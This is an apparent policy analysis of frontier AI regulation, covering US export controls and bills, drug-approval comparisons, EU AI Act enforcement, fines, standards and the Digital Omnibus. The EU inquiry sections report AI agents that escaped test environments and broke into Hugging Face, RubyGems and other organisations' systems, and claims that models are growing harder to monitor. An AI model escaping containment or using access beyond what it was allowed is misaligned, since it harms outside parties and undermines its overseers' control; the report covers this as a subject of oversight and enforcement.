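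Secret rules also make favouritism easier. The Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic after labelling it a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that other models with similar hacking abilities were not subject to the controls. According to CEPA, a think tank, the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch. The James Madison Institute worries that if a company needs approval to earn money, a president could make demands of it, such as changes to what its model may say.

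The treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against the idea that the government was simply punishing Anthropic, though a limited launch is much milder than a recall. Outsiders can't check whether officials treated the two companies alike, because there is no published standard. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe models, as long as the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

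### Three proposals for a federal law

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency brake. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and that the House referred it to two committees.

Under the bill, developers could normally release a model without permission. But the Secretary could suspend or restrict one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a present or impending danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to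 justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private assessor with access to their unredacted records. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. The Secretary could not have made the necessary finding if Anthropic's account of the Fable flaw is correct, but might have been able to if Sacks's account is correct, and would then have had to defend the finding at a hearing. A future administration could still try to get around the bill by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export control.

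Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would make the government go to court before it could block a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government would have to show that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would need no licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Requiring a judge's approval first is a better safeguard against a vindictive official than holding a hearing after a model is blocked. But the public could go on using a dangerous model while the government prepared its case, and anyone could copy an open one. A temporary order that a judge reviewed within days would keep most of the protection against vindictive officials. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording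 that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to a November report in the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Officials would not have to prove that a particular model was dangerous, because Congress would already have judged the whole category to be dangerous. Disputes would instead be about which systems the definitions cover. Reason argued that the list of precursor traits would make some of today's AI illegal.

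Neither introduced bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

### The comparison with drug approval

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by complexity and danger. It would leave some alone, set standards for many, and require companies to get its approval before selling the most dangerous ones. Tutt argued that learning algorithms resemble drugs because even experts often cannot predict their effects by examining them, victims may struggle to trace the harm to its cause, and a great many people may use the product before a court hears the first case.

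Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more sceptical in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought drug-style approval would fit frontier AI poorly if legislators simply copied it. One difficulty is defining the product. A pill contains the same molecule after approval as before, but a developer can update a model every few weeks, and a customer can give it new tools the same day. Regulators also know roughly what harms to look for in a drug trial, such as liver damage, while nobody may have thought of some of the harms from AI. AI's harms can also spread well beyond the user, and several companies may share responsibility for them.

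Slow review is another difficulty. The FDA usually aims to review a new drug in about ten months, after years of trials. AISI estimates that a leading open model is only four to seven months behind frontier models at hacking, so criminals could probably download an equally capable hacking model before a frontier model finished a ten-month review. A long review only works if it also covers open models and foreign developers.

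Licensing could give AI developers the same reason to pay for good tests that the 1962 law gave drug companies. The comparison with drug regulation is weaker for the release decision itself, because a successful trial gives the FDA fairly direct evidence that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, whereas AI tests are better at showing danger than safety. An AI regulator could therefore more easily justify refusing models that had a dangerous ability and inadequate safeguards than certifying the rest as safe.

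### When a month's delay is worth it

Suppose a review delays a model by a month, which costs the developer and its customers $500 million in all. Suppose also that a serious accident with the model would cost $20 billion. If *p* is the probability that the review averts the accident, it pays for itself when

*p* × $20 billion > $500 million, so *p* > 2.5%.

The cost of the evaluators hardly matters. Five people working for 21 days would cost about €70,000 at the €150,000 a year assumed earlier.

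The model's chance of causing an accident has to be higher than 2.5% for the review to be worthwhile, because the evaluators may miss the danger or nobody may act on it. If the evaluators find the danger 60% of the time and the developer then fixes it 80% of the time, the review averts 48% of accidents. The chance of an accident would then need to be at least 2.5% / 0.48 ≈ 5.2%.

| Cost of the accident | Chance of averting it at which review pays | Chance that the model would cause it |
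|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | Above 100%, so review never pays |
| $20 billion | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| $200 billion | 0.25% | 0.52% |

False alarms raise these figures. If one review in ten holds back a harmless model for two more months, the average cost rises by $100 million, and *p* for the $20 billion accident has to exceed 3%.

The $500 million is an assumption, and the true cost could be quite different. Customers who wait can keep using the older model, so they lose only the improvement. The developer may lose sales, but a rival would gain them. A review that overlaps with the developer's own final tests might add ten days instead of thirty. But a delay can also cause harm if security teams need the new model to find flaws before attackers do. EFF cites an open letter in which security experts made this complaint about the controls on Anthropic's models.

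The calculation is a good argument for reviewing only a few models. If each review causes $500 million in delays, reviewing all 36 major releases assumed earlier would cost $18 billion a year, and the reviews would have to avert a $20 billion accident almost every year to justify that. Reviewing only the strongest model from each of six developers would cost $3 billion a year, which is worthwhile if it averts one such accident every six or seven years. Nobody can measure these probabilities well. Disagreements about mandatory review are often about the bottom row of the table and whether an accident on that scale is realistic.

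### Models that stay inside the company

All these calculations assume that the harm comes after release. Waiting periods, sales licences and China's filing system would not affect the in-house hacking model in the hypothetical case. Under the American order, the 30 days are counted back from the date a developer plans to share a model with partners.

Blocking a release can give the developer a stronger reason to use the model internally, because internal use becomes the only way to earn money from it. A ban on release also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

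The letter of 12 June did affect use inside a company. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models but let their American colleagues keep using them. Rozenshtein warned that controls like this could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A restriction based on nationality also doesn't prevent an agent from misbehaving on its own.

Drug law deals with the equivalent problem by starting oversight earlier. Before a company gives an experimental drug to volunteers, it generally has to apply to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. A similar AI rule could require developers to notify the regulator before they connect a model to the internet or to their own systems, if its hacking ability is above some level. The regulator would then have a short time to ask for better safeguards. Mackenzie Arnold of the research institute LawAI has called for more visibility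 into internal deployments and for clear government powers to respond, "in place before the next major incident".

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this. The Secretary's emergency orders could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release, and large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they use in-house. But the bill counts a developer as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over three years, so, like California's law, it leaves out start-ups without revenue. The Secretary could order such a start-up to stop using a dangerous model, but would first have to learn about the model from someone else.

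## Investigating and penalising developers

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers exist only in a bill, but the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its first major case concerns AI agents that left test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. By early December the Commission had questioned both companies more than once but had penalised neither.

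### How an EU investigation works

According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool for assessing compliance and clearing up questions. If these informal talks don't resolve its concerns, the office can use its formal powers.

The mildest investigative power is a request for information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets European Commission officials demand the documents that the Act already requires, or anything else they need to judge whether a company complies. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company stays responsible if the reply is misleading.

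If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting the AI Board. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The European Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of what the testers do. Otherwise a developer could read the officials' questions and train its next model to answer them well.

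Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a company meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores the request can be fined. Before the Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". So even after an alarming incident report, officials have to test the model before they can order a developer to cut its agents off from the internet. The unit responsible for testing had 36 staff when the powers began. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

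Companies also have a right to respond under the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* shows that this right comes from EU product law, which normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect.

A company can end the matter earlier by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, where companies often avoid a formal finding that they broke the law by promising to change their behaviour. Such a deal can bring better safeguards within months, but other developers learn less about what the law requires than they would from a formal finding.

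The last step is a fine, which the European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows if a company intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, answers a request badly, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for bad answers and refused access, but that figure comes from an article of the Act that does not cover these cases.

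Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the offence to act. Each formal step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

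The procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in an emergency, before it opens a case. The Commission can keep a model off the market if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A company might challenge this power in court, because the Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures and the Commission wrote the regulation itself.

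### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is looking at incidents that happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two main ones. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) adds a May incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report that the Act required on the May incident.

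The inquiry has moved from general questions to specific ones:

- On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Some concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency.
- By 14 October the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after judging the documents they had supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the story.
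- In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on the incidents and their response. Uuk reports that it also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.
- On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests in August. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, says the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the office, whereas both developers were already in contact with it. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. Mätzler reports that companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions.

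The date of the October requests is also uncertain. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives 14 October, but Virkkunen spoke of requests as already sent in a speech that day. One topic was whether developers run their models in environments they can't break out of.

The Commission's public warnings have been stronger than its actions. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control, and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Almost three months later, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, according to a statement quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

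Opening proceedings would start a case that could end in a fine, but it would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. The Commission could keep asking questions and testing models during the case. The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, so officials had some technical knowledge of these companies' models before the specific requests went out.

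### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The outcome of an investigation may depend on Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* page. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, but the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

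On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover the escapes. A hacking evaluation is a test, and the developers meant their agents to stay inside a simulated network. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on whether a system meets the Act's requirements. An agent that escapes by accident doesn't fit this definition very well. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market. He said experts have not yet agreed how far the office can use its powers over a model that a company is only testing.

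The Commission takes a broader view. It told Tech Policy Press that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model". According to the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, this lifecycle begins with "the large pre-training run". On this view, a developer that fails to contain its model during testing has breached its duty under the Act to manage that risk. Faisal also reports that officials look at effects, so a company loses the exemption when its agent harms people outside the laboratory, such as European users of Hugging Face.

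The lifecycle argument works best for a model that the company eventually sells. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the duties extend back to pre-training once a model qualifies as a general-purpose model. But the Act's definition leaves out unreleased research models, so a company that never releases a model may never acquire duties that would cover the test. The guidelines are also only the Commission's interpretation, which the Court of Justice could reject.

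Pistillo (2025) offers a position between the two in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum written before the incidents. Pistillo argues that the exclusion for testing ends when a company starts using a model, even if only its own staff can use it. The reasoning is that the Act covers AI systems that a company supplies for its own use in the EU, and that under one of the Act's recitals, a model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into such a system. On this reading, a model that writes code for OpenAI's engineers in Dublin could fall under the Act months before any customer sees it.

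Pistillo, who works at the evaluator Apollo Research, also reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly. EU chemicals law distinguishes laboratory research, usually on less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, from research aimed at making a product. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but one that helps build the company's next product would not. Pistillo admits that the distinction is blurry, since science can be done on a very large scale and discoveries often end up in products.

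Under this interpretation, the Act would cover the in-house hacking model in the invented case above, at least if staff in the EU used it. The Act would not cover a model the company had only tested, so this interpretation doesn't fully support the Commission either.

The Commission's case is strongest where the model was already on the EU market. Faisal reports that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. If Anthropic had already placed either of the first two on the EU market when it ran the tests, its tests of that model did not happen before release, so the exclusion doesn't apply to them. The Commission would have a much harder case on the unreleased model, unless Anthropic was already using it for other work.

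The timing of the Hugging Face break-in could also complicate a fine. It happened in July, a month before the Commission could impose fines, so OpenAI could argue that penalising its conduct then would be retroactive. The Commission could reply that the duty had existed since August 2025, or base its case on failures that continued after its power to fine began, such as a missing report.

If the Act does apply, the companies can't avoid a fine just by showing that they didn't want their agents to get out, because the Commission only has to show negligence. It might point to OpenAI's decision to let training continue in May after its staff had noticed abnormal communications. Gori raises the question of whether a release was unwanted in the context of EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will.

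The Commission can also make progress without settling the dispute, because both companies sell general-purpose models in the EU and must answer questions about whether those models comply. A misleading answer is itself an offence. Preventing the next escape is harder because, as Trinity College Dublin researcher Harshvardhan Pandit pointed out to Soares, a company told to withdraw a model can say it has already replaced it. Pandit wants regulators to clarify what safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a developer fixes the problem.

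### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker described the basic logic of deterrence in 1968. If *p* is the chance of being penalised, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking a rule, a company that cares only about money will obey when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could gain $200 million by skipping a required safety assessment and launching a model early. The maximum EU fine would be 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. The company would expect to lose money by cheating if it had more than about a 13% chance of paying that fine. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the penalty were certain.

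| Law | Maximum fine | For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU, banned uses of AI | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | $3.5 billion, about 26 days of revenue |
| EU, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion, about 11 days of revenue |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About 10 minutes of revenue, then about 32 |
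| California | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes of revenue |
| South Korea | 30 million won (about $20,000) | About 13 seconds of revenue |

State fines can add up if a court counts many violations, but California would need to prove 1,500 of them to match the European maximum.

The European figure also overstates the likely fine. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a fine of $150 million, a tenth of the maximum, would be less than the company gained by cheating. The maximum is based on turnover in the preceding year, which can be much lower than current revenue. If the company had grown from $15 billion to $50 billion in a year, the maximum would be $450 million.

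Agents usually escape because a company was careless, and a penalty can also give companies a financial reason to be careful. Suppose spending $20 million on better containment would cut the yearly chance of a serious escape from 10% to 2%, and half of serious escapes lead to a fine. If the fine is $1.5 billion, the containment saves the company an average of 0.08 × 0.5 × $1.5 billion = $60 million a year, so it is a good investment. If the fine is $1 million, the containment saves an average of $40,000 a year, far less than it costs.

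Losing access to a market can cost more than a fine. If European customers provide a fifth of the company's revenue, a three-month withdrawal of all its models would cost it $2.5 billion. Officials are reluctant to order a withdrawal because it would also hurt hospitals and businesses that rely on the models. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises European companies to plan for one, for example by trying out a second supplier.

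### Lawsuits and inquiries in the United States

American authorities have mostly relied on older laws. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, which the state says was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Like the Medicare breach, the break-in probably doesn't count as a critical incident under the state's frontier AI law. A lawsuit over careless conduct avoids this problem. Whether the model was on the market also matters less in such a lawsuit, since a company can be careless with a model it isn't selling.

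A lawsuit has other advantages over an administrative inquiry. The state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and the public may eventually see some of this evidence. But the state has to persuade a court that OpenAI owed a duty it failed to meet, and OpenAI can appeal. A settlement could require better containment without establishing other developers' legal duties.

Other states have focused on harm to users. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. According to an October article in Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Courts are used to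 claims that a company misled its customers, so these cases may be easier to prove than one about an escaped agent, but they would do little about a model that no customer uses.

CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

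The FTC can investigate AI developers without a new AI law, because it already has power over unfair and deceptive practices. But it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It first has to obtain an order forbidding the conduct, and can then seek penalties of about $53,000 per violation if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for breaking a privacy order, but this came in 2019, seven years after the order.

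### How quickly the Commission might act

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of how quickly it acts. The law's duties for the largest platforms began in late August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, almost four months later, on 18 December. A similar interval after the Commission's new powers began would put a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in about December 2026.

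X's penalty took much longer. The Commission sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. At that pace, OpenAI or Anthropic would receive a fine in late 2028. The AI Office could easily be slower. Christoph notes that the platform team had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. The AI Office also has to settle the dispute over testing, which has no obvious parallel in the case against X.

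Political pressure could add to the delay. Later in the month that the Commission fined X, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the platform law, from entering the country. A fine against a leading American AI developer would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

The Commission acted far more quickly when it threatened interim measures to obtain commitments. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and warned that it might suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended the programme two days later. In August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made binding TikTok's promise to permanently withdraw the programme from the EU.

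OpenAI and Anthropic might accept a similar deal and commit to watching hacking tests as they run and keeping tested agents off the internet. This would spare the Commission a court fight over Article 2(8) and could apply to the next round of tests. But in the TikTok case, anyone could see that the feature was gone, whereas the AI Office would need someone watching the tests to know whether a developer was keeping its promise.

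## Revising rules as the technology changes

If the Court of Justice decides that the AI Act does not cover a hacking test that goes wrong, only a new law can cover it. The Act took more than three years to come into force after the Commission proposed it. Legislators therefore leave some decisions to officials, engineers or a later legislature, so that some rules can change without amending the statute.

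| Tool | Example | Who decides | How long it takes | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | EU code for general-purpose models | Outside experts draft it and the Commission judges whether it is adequate | About ten months | The Commission; any developer can also refuse to sign |
| Adjustable threshold | Article 51 of the AI Act | The Commission | Drafting time plus three to six months | The European Parliament or the Council |
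| Yearly review | California's SB 53 | A state department recommends and the legislature decides | About a year per change | Either chamber or the governor |
| Technical standard | EN 18286 on quality management | European standards bodies, then the Commission | 41 months for the first one | National standards bodies or the Commission |
| Guidance | EU guidelines on transparency | The Commission | About ten months | Nobody, but courts can disagree with it |
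| Sandbox | Spain's trial of high-risk systems | A national authority and the companies taking part | Eight months from choosing companies to publishing lessons | The authority |
| Expiry clause | Utah's AI Policy Act | The legislature | Set by the expiry date | Either chamber or the governor can block renewal |

### Codes, thresholds and yearly reviews

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and leaves most of the detail to the Code of Practice. Independent experts started drafting the Code in autumn 2024 and published it in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Replacing an outdated test in the Code would be much quicker than amending the Act, but a developer can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did.

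The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed how the Commission approves codes. Previously, the Commission could make a code valid across the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision that a committee of member states can block. Now it publishes its own assessment of whether the code is adequate. The committee can therefore no longer block a revised code, but the Commission has also lost the power to make the code binding on developers that refuse to sign.

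Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold for systemic risk through a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The change takes effect unless a majority of all members of Parliament or a large majority of governments in the Council votes to block it. This power is fairly quick to use, but it is narrow because the EU treaties let legislators delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The Commission can lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but it could not use a delegated act to extend the Act to models that never leave the company.

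SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes, but the legislature decides whether to make them. Most California laws take effect the January after they pass, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would probably not change the law before January 2028. By then, more efficient training may already have put some dangerous models below the compute threshold.

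### Guidance, trials and expiry dates

Guidance is the easiest of these tools to update, because nobody outside the Commission has to approve it. On 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duties on chatbots and deepfakes began, the Commission published guidelines on how to meet them. Simmons & Simmons notes that the guidelines cover AI agents, including how an agent should disclose whom it is acting for. The Act contains little about agents, so officials used guidance to explain how an existing duty applies to them. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a court could read the Act differently.

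Guidance can also be late. The Act required guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but they were still a draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports a complaint from Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel that the process takes too long and favours established companies.

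A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company develops or tests a product under a plan agreed with the regulator. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the plan in good faith avoids administrative fines, but it still has to pay for any harm it causes. The Omnibus gave member states until August 2027 to open at least one sandbox each, a year longer than before, and let the AI Office run its own. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in April 2025, and that December its AI agency published 16 guides to complying with the Act.

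Through its sandbox, Utah's Office of AI Policy can sign an agreement that reduces a company's legal duties or penalties for a limited time. Its first agreement was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers. The office also studied mental health chatbots in general, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data. Trials like this suit products with few users and modest risks. They would be much less suitable for the in-house hacking model in the hypothetical case above, because an agent that escapes can harm people who never agreed to take part.

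Utah also put an expiry date on its AI Policy Act. The law would have lapsed in May 2025, but the legislature extended it to July 2027. An expiry date forces legislators to review a law and requires its supporters to find the votes to keep it. But a useful law may lapse because legislators are busy fighting over something else. A US law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress took six weeks to revive it.

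### Why the European standards were late

Many of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are vague on purpose. For example, hiring software must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the software's maker should be able to use a technical standard to choose and measure that level. The European Commission requests the standards, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC writes them, and national standards bodies vote on them. The Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company can rely on the standard to show that it complies only after the reference is published.

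The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared, and set a deadline of April 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee, gives the revised deadline as August 2026, the month the first high-risk duties would begin. Even if the committee had met the new deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

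The committee blamed the technical difficulty of the work, the need for agreement among participants from more than 20 countries, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry group on AI quality, adds that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice to write down. Engineers have tested electrical cables for over a century but have no comparable tradition of judging whether hiring software is fair. Smith also describes heated arguments within the committee over working methods and who could take part. Europe has waited even longer for some simpler standards, and Smith says the revision of one for cement has dragged on for more than a decade.

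CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two shortcuts the standards bodies took in October 2025. A small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. The committee would then leave any comments from the consultation for the next version. This saves months, but if a consumer group spots a flaw, companies may use the flawed version before it is corrected.

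The first standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for AI governance, so it covers a company's procedures, not how biased a hiring tool may be. The other standards were still in development that month, according to an updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, so their developers have only the Code.

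Standards committees can settle questions that matter a great deal to outsiders, such as which bias tests a hiring tool needs. Consumer groups and non-profits may take part, but large companies can more easily spare an engineer for years of meetings. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

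### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to start the rules for high-risk AI only when standards or other help with compliance existed. Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, would have had six months from then, and AI built into regulated products a year, with final dates in case the help never came. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept only the final dates. The start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

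White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators separated the amendment from a larger package on digital law and fast-tracked it so that it would take effect before the original rules applied. It took eight months and entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before that deadline.

Businesses had pushed for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. Niestadt records that telecoms groups wanted the high-risk rules to wait until a year after the standards were ready. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that legislators eventually chose. Non-profit groups and members of the public argued that no delay was necessary.

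One clear advantage of fixed dates is that they give companies less reason to stall. Under the Commission's plan, companies with engineers on the standards committee could have delayed their own duties, at least until the final dates, by arguing over drafts. With fixed dates, slow drafting only leaves them less time to prepare.

Supporters of the delay say it makes sense to have standards in place before the rules apply. Without a standard, each company has to work out alone what "appropriate" accuracy means, and might later learn that the regulator disagrees. Smith cites EU cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers planned to pay for outside assessments because there was no standard. Many countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe thought the extension was reasonable.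 The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million.

Critics call the proposal a retreat. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory described it as "an unprecedented attack on digital rights", and the consumer organisation BEUC objected that it went far beyond targeted changes. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical. The Omnibus also weakened a duty to ensure staff understand AI, which was unrelated to the missing standards. The AI Act already let the Commission write its own substitute rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies did not produce the standards.

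The delay will also have effects after the new deadline. With some exceptions, such as systems meant for public authorities, the Act exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the rules start, until their makers significantly change the design. The Omnibus confirms that the exemption covers later copies of the same system. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years, while a competitor that launches one a month later would have to comply.

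Sequencing better explains the new dates, because the standards were missing and the Omnibus tightened the law elsewhere, for example by banning sexual images made without consent. But the wide exemption for older systems makes the delay more harmful than its supporters admit. A second postponement in 2027 would be much harder to defend.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested a more radical way to keep rules current in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve it. Every developer would have to buy regulation from one of them. The private regulator would write the detailed rules and inspect its clients. It could adopt a better test as soon as it had one, and win clients by finding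 cheaper ways to reach the same outcome.

The main objection to private regulators is that they might compete by being lenient, since developers could shop around as bond issuers did among credit rating agencies. The market would also have only perhaps half a dozen large clients, so losing one might put a regulator out of business.

Hadfield and Clark reply that the government would regulate the regulators. It would check whether each one achieved the required outcome and withdraw the licence of any that didn't, so a lenient regulator would risk losing its whole business. This is a good reply where harm is common and easy to count, as with biased hiring decisions, but a weaker one for rare disasters. Suppose a lenient regulator has two clients, each with a 5% chance of a catastrophic accident every year. The chance that neither has one in five years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the regulator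 would probably keep a clean record. The government would have to test some of the models itself to find out what the regulator had missed.

In 2023, Paolo Bova and colleagues modelled a market of private regulators paid by the government and found that rewarding them only when they caught unsafe behaviour could backfire. Developers would adapt to the level of scrutiny, leaving regulators little reason to improve their methods. In the model, it worked better to pay all regulators except those that missed something they should have caught.

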